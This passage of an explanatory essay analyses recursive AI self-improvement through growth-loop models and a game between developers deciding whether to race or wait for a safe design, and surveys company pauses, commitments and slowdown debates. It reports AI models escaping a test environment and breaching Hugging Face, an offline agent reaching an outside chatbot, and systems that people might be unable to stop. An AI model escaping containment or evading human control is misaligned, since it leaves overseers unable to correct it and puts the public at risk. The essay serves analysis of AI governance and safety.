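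Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert suggests that a researcher can usefully direct three or four, and that some people can manage 30 or 40, but that few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas. Someone still has to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which he regards as a smaller but permanent source of friction.

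His forecast of nearly linear progress already looks too low for Anthropic, where METR found that the pace had roughly doubled. But we would also expect a doubling if AI had sped up the easier parts of the work and the harder parts had not yet become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves some of the algorithms a model depends on, until the ones it can't improve limit further progress.

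A stable design could stop revisions from damaging abilities that earlier ones had gained, but it wouldn't give agents better research judgement or more varied ideas. That damage is only one of several losses, though preventing it might be enough to make progress accelerate if the loop is near the threshold. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of the loop is the product of its links, and the threshold is 1. Suppose the product would be 1.3 without losses, and friction weakens each of three links by a tenth. The product falls to 0.95 (1.3 × 0.9³), and self-improvement gradually slows. If a stable design repaired one link, the product would rise to 1.05 and progress would accelerate. Ord considers present measurements too rough and noisy to show what a loop so close to the borderline will do, so nobody could reliably use them to tell these two cases apart.

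## Would developers wait for a safe design?

Growth models assume that developers let the loop run as fast as it can. An AI might hold back from building its successor, but for now companies and governments make that decision, and they could hold back too. Whether they do depends on how dangerous they think RSI is and what they expect their rivals to do.

### A game with two players

Conitzer models the choice as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start RSI. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and its rival nothing, but it causes expected damage r to each player. If both start, each suffers expected damage of 2r.

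| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | A gets 1 − 2r, B gets 1 − 2r | A gets 1 − r, B gets −r |
| **A waits** | A gets −r, B gets 1 − r | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, starting changes A's result by 1 − r, so A starts if r is below 1 and waits if r is above 1. B reasons the same way. When r is 1/4, both start and each gets 1/2, which is better than if neither had started. When r is 3/4, both still start, but each gets −1/2, and both would have done better if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. When r is 3/2, both wait, because starting would hurt even the player that did it.

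Conitzer then changes one assumption, so that RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. In that case a second RSI process adds no risk, and if both players start one, each gets 1 − r.

| Damage r | If the damage adds up | If a second start adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| 1/2 to 1 | Both start and lose (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Both start and gain |
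| Above 1 | Both wait | Both start or both wait, depending on what each expects (Stag Hunt) |

In a Stag Hunt, everyone does best if all players cooperate, but cooperating alone is the worst choice. With r at 3/2, a player whose rival has started gets −1/2 by joining and −3/2 by waiting. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well enjoy some too. He suggests that people used to lighting small candles could drift into this bad outcome out of habit once only large ones were on sale.

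He thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions. If a second start added half as much damage as the first, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1 and a Stag Hunt for r between 1 and 2. If r were above 2, no one would have a reason to start.

The two games call for different remedies. In the Stag Hunt with r at 3/2, a player should wait if it is more than two-thirds sure its rival will. Inspections that provide this assurance could be enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with r at 3/4, a player gains 1/4 by starting even if it is certain its rival is waiting, so only a penalty larger than 1/4 would stop it. A government could impose such a penalty on the companies it regulates, but nobody can easily impose one on both the United States and China.

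### Adding a safe design to the game

Suppose someone finds a safe design that removes all risk from its user's RSI, with no downside. If both players use it, each gets a payoff of 1, and neither has a reason to switch to an unsafe one. At r = 3/4 with damage that adds up, they would have started RSI even without the design, so it makes takeoff safer but no earlier. At r = 3/2 they would have waited, so the design makes takeoff happen earlier.

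A partly safe design can do harm. If it halves the danger of each start, cutting r from 3/2 to 3/4, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players then start and get −1/2, whereas before they both waited and got 0.

Now suppose the safe design is slower and brings a benefit of only 0.8. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that one real safeguard, monitoring, takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, before counting any delays. With r at 3/4 and damage that adds up, both players still choose the safe design, since each gives up 0.2 of benefit to avoid causing itself 0.75 of damage.

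But a slower player may also lose out to a faster one. If a player that skips the precautions can take 0.6 from a rival that doesn't, in customers or military advantage for instance, the results are as follows:

| | B uses the safe design | B uses the fast, unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the safe design** | Both get 0.8 | A gets −0.55, B gets 0.85 |
| **A uses the fast, unsafe one** | A gets 0.85, B gets −0.55 | Both get −0.5 |

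Developers again face a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though a safe design is available to all of them. In this version, they use the safe design only if the benefit they give up by going slower, plus what a faster rival could take, is less than r.

The Stag Hunt is more encouraging. With r at 3/2 and the same 0.8 benefit, but no loss to a faster rival, a player should use the safe design if it sees more than about a 13% chance that its rival will do the same. Without the design, a player should wait only if it sees more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will wait too. The required chance falls because cooperating alone now pays 0.8 instead of nothing. If a faster rival could again take 0.6, it would rise to about 53%.

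### What would count as safe enough?

All these calculations treat r as a known number, but people are far from agreeing on one. Conitzer's working group showed this at the October 2026 meeting run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group's leader wanted specific, achievable conditions for going ahead, but one member couldn't imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others, all sceptical, spent two sessions listing conditions in a spreadsheet. These ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security, to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems, to ensuring that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

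Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a much more powerful version of today's AI that would easily hack systems and prove theorems but stay mostly in the digital world. Others pictured AI that ran factories and robots but still reasoned in ways people could follow. A third possibility was AI whose understanding of the world was so far beyond us that asking for our views would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

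Better computer security would help a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the last. The outcome also affects what a safe design has to do, because a system could remain willing to stop when told, but its overseers might not know when to tell it to. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would tell which outcome to expect, and he would like that to be clear before anyone starts.

The people at the meeting were more worried about RSI than most of the industry, so their scepticism isn't representative. But others also find it hard to set conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to develop oversight of self-improving systems, finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

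### What the companies have committed to

OpenAI's chief scientist set out the company's principle in September 2026, writing in *An Alien Mind* that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety" (Pachocki, 2026). *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* paraphrased this as development moving as quickly as confidence in safety allows (Kumari, 2026). Pachocki's wording sets an upper limit on speed, while the paraphrase suggests that developers should move as fast as that limit permits.

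Pachocki also thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until there are shared safety standards.

OpenAI has paused some of its model training twice. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. In late September, it stopped training its most advanced models after an agent that was supposed to be offline reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that training restarted in October without internet access.

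OpenAI has since added formal requirements. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

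These pauses show that a company will stop for a few weeks even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage, but not that it would wait years for a safe design. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough to restart.

Anthropic's position depends more on what others do. In 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy called for stronger safeguards once AI could compress two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, into a single year. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but this doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold, because METR compared it with a later period and used a different measure.

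In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November, when it organised a statement calling the company unsafe. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic now says it would slow down or temporarily pause if its global competitors verifiably did the same. That policy is sensible if developers are in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma a company that cared only about its own result would break such a promise as soon as its rivals had stopped.

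Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic later delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks but said this was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to. So neither company is waiting for a safe design before it continues, though both say they will slow down when particular safeguards fall short.

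### The call to slow down, and who rejected it

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary.

Amodei went further on 12 September, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that he published an essay urging the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. Companies would keep developing models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Democratic governments would help companies coordinate, and authoritarian governments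 such as China's would be involved later.

Amodei saw little sense in proposals for a slowdown in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently by themselves or do much harm. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports Amodei's view that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the Anthropic CEO's call for slower AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work. One of those details is competition law. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that regulators might not let rival companies agree on a pace.

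Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected the idea of an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to align their models because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask. He also pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that companies should pause if they find a product unsafe but otherwise "run as fast as they can". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports both views in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

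Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that customers can see, but less well for RSI. A model that a company uses internally to build its successor has no outside customers, and the worst faults may not appear until several generations later.

President Trump called fears of AI destroying the world a "hoax". The analyst Gene Munster expected any slowdown to be like going from 200 miles an hour to 195, and gave the Prisoner's Dilemma as one reason. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits negotiated by the leading laboratories, because he worried that the laboratories would protect their own commercial advantage.

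These disagreements matter in Conitzer's game because the players may estimate r differently. A developer that puts r at 1/4 will start regardless of what the others do. If a second start adds no damage, a more cautious developer that puts r at 3/2 then does better by starting too. One confident player could therefore start a race that most of the others don't want.

### Can rivals check on one another?

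A developer that is willing to wait if its rivals wait needs some way to know what they are doing. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the agreements cover access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. For example, Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports.

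In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) look for policies that work well across a range of plausible paths for AI, so that governments can act without guessing the speed of takeoff. They found that nobody systematically reports how much research AI companies have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how far improvements come from AI's own ideas. Regular figures on all three would help in a Stag Hunt, because they would probably reveal a rival that was preparing to start.

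They also treat AI research agents as a security problem, because these agents have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence the systems it helped build. Better security is useful however fast AI advances, and without it a developer with a safe design couldn't be sure it was still running that design.

### Three ways a safe design could arrive

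How a safe design affects takeoff depends on who has it, when they get it, and what developers would have done without it.

| | If developers would have waited | If developers would have raced |
|---|---|---|
| **Found first and shared** | Faster, since they no longer have to wait | Safer, and slower if the design costs time |
| **Found first and kept secret** | Faster, and more dangerous if a rival responds with an unsafe design | About as fast, and only partly safer |
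| **Found after an unsafe system is running** | Doesn't arise, since someone has already started | Slower if people can still stop that system, otherwise probably no slower and little safer |

Sharing the design is the best case for safety, provided that the design is complete and its users don't remove the parts that let people correct it. Two developers that were waiting at r = 3/2 could both start and get the full benefit. If they were already racing, adopting the design might slow them down a little. For example, a developer that spent a fifth of its time on checks would need 15 months to do 12 months' work.

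Keeping a safe design secret can backfire. Suppose both developers are waiting at r = 3/2, a second start adds no damage, and A finds a safe design. A starts, but B can't tell that A's system is safe, so it assumes that the risk is already there and starts an unsafe system to get the benefits. B's system exposes both to the full damage, and each ends up with −1/2. If A could prove that its system was safe, even without revealing how it worked, B would do better to keep waiting, unless its loss from falling behind would be more than 1/2. Even if B never responded, A alone would control the most capable AI system, which might be safe only for A.

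If an unsafe system is already running and people can still stop it, they could rebuild it with the new design, and the interruption would slow takeoff. OpenAI was able to pause its work because its models, even though they had escaped, didn't prevent the company from doing so.

If they can't stop the unsafe system, a safe one would have to catch up. Suppose the unsafe system has a six-month start and doubles in ability every month, while the safe one starts at the same level but doubles every 1.25 months because of its checks. A year after the safe system starts, the unsafe one has doubled 18 times and the safe one fewer than ten, which makes the unsafe one about 340 times as capable. The safe system's developers would be under great pressure to drop the checks. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other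 AI systems, though he warns against using it to excuse recklessness.

### Would a safe design bring a faster takeoff or a slower one?

One view is that a safe design would speed up takeoff by removing the reason to pause. Most commitments to slow down are tied to gaps in safety. Amodei wants time to improve alignment, and OpenAI's pauses ended once it had strengthened its safeguards. At the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. A proven safe design would greatly raise that confidence.

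Others argue that a safe design would allow a slower, more deliberate pace. If people can stop a system after each generation, they can decide each time whether to build the next one, instead of taking a single gamble at the start. A safe design also wouldn't remove every reason to go slowly. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people could understand. They think society should decide how far superintelligence goes. OpenAI has also said that rapid RSI isn't necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that whether to proceed should depend partly on informed democratic choices.

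The first view probably predicts better what developers would do, though the second is right about what a safe design would make possible. A developer that doubled its system's ability every month would make it about 4,000 times as capable in a year, while one that stopped to consult people and doubled it every three months would make it 16 times as capable. A safe design would let either developer pause, but the other could keep going. Keeping to the slower pace would take an agreement that covered both, which might be easier to reach before anyone has the design, while each still has its own reason to wait because it fears an unsafe takeoff.
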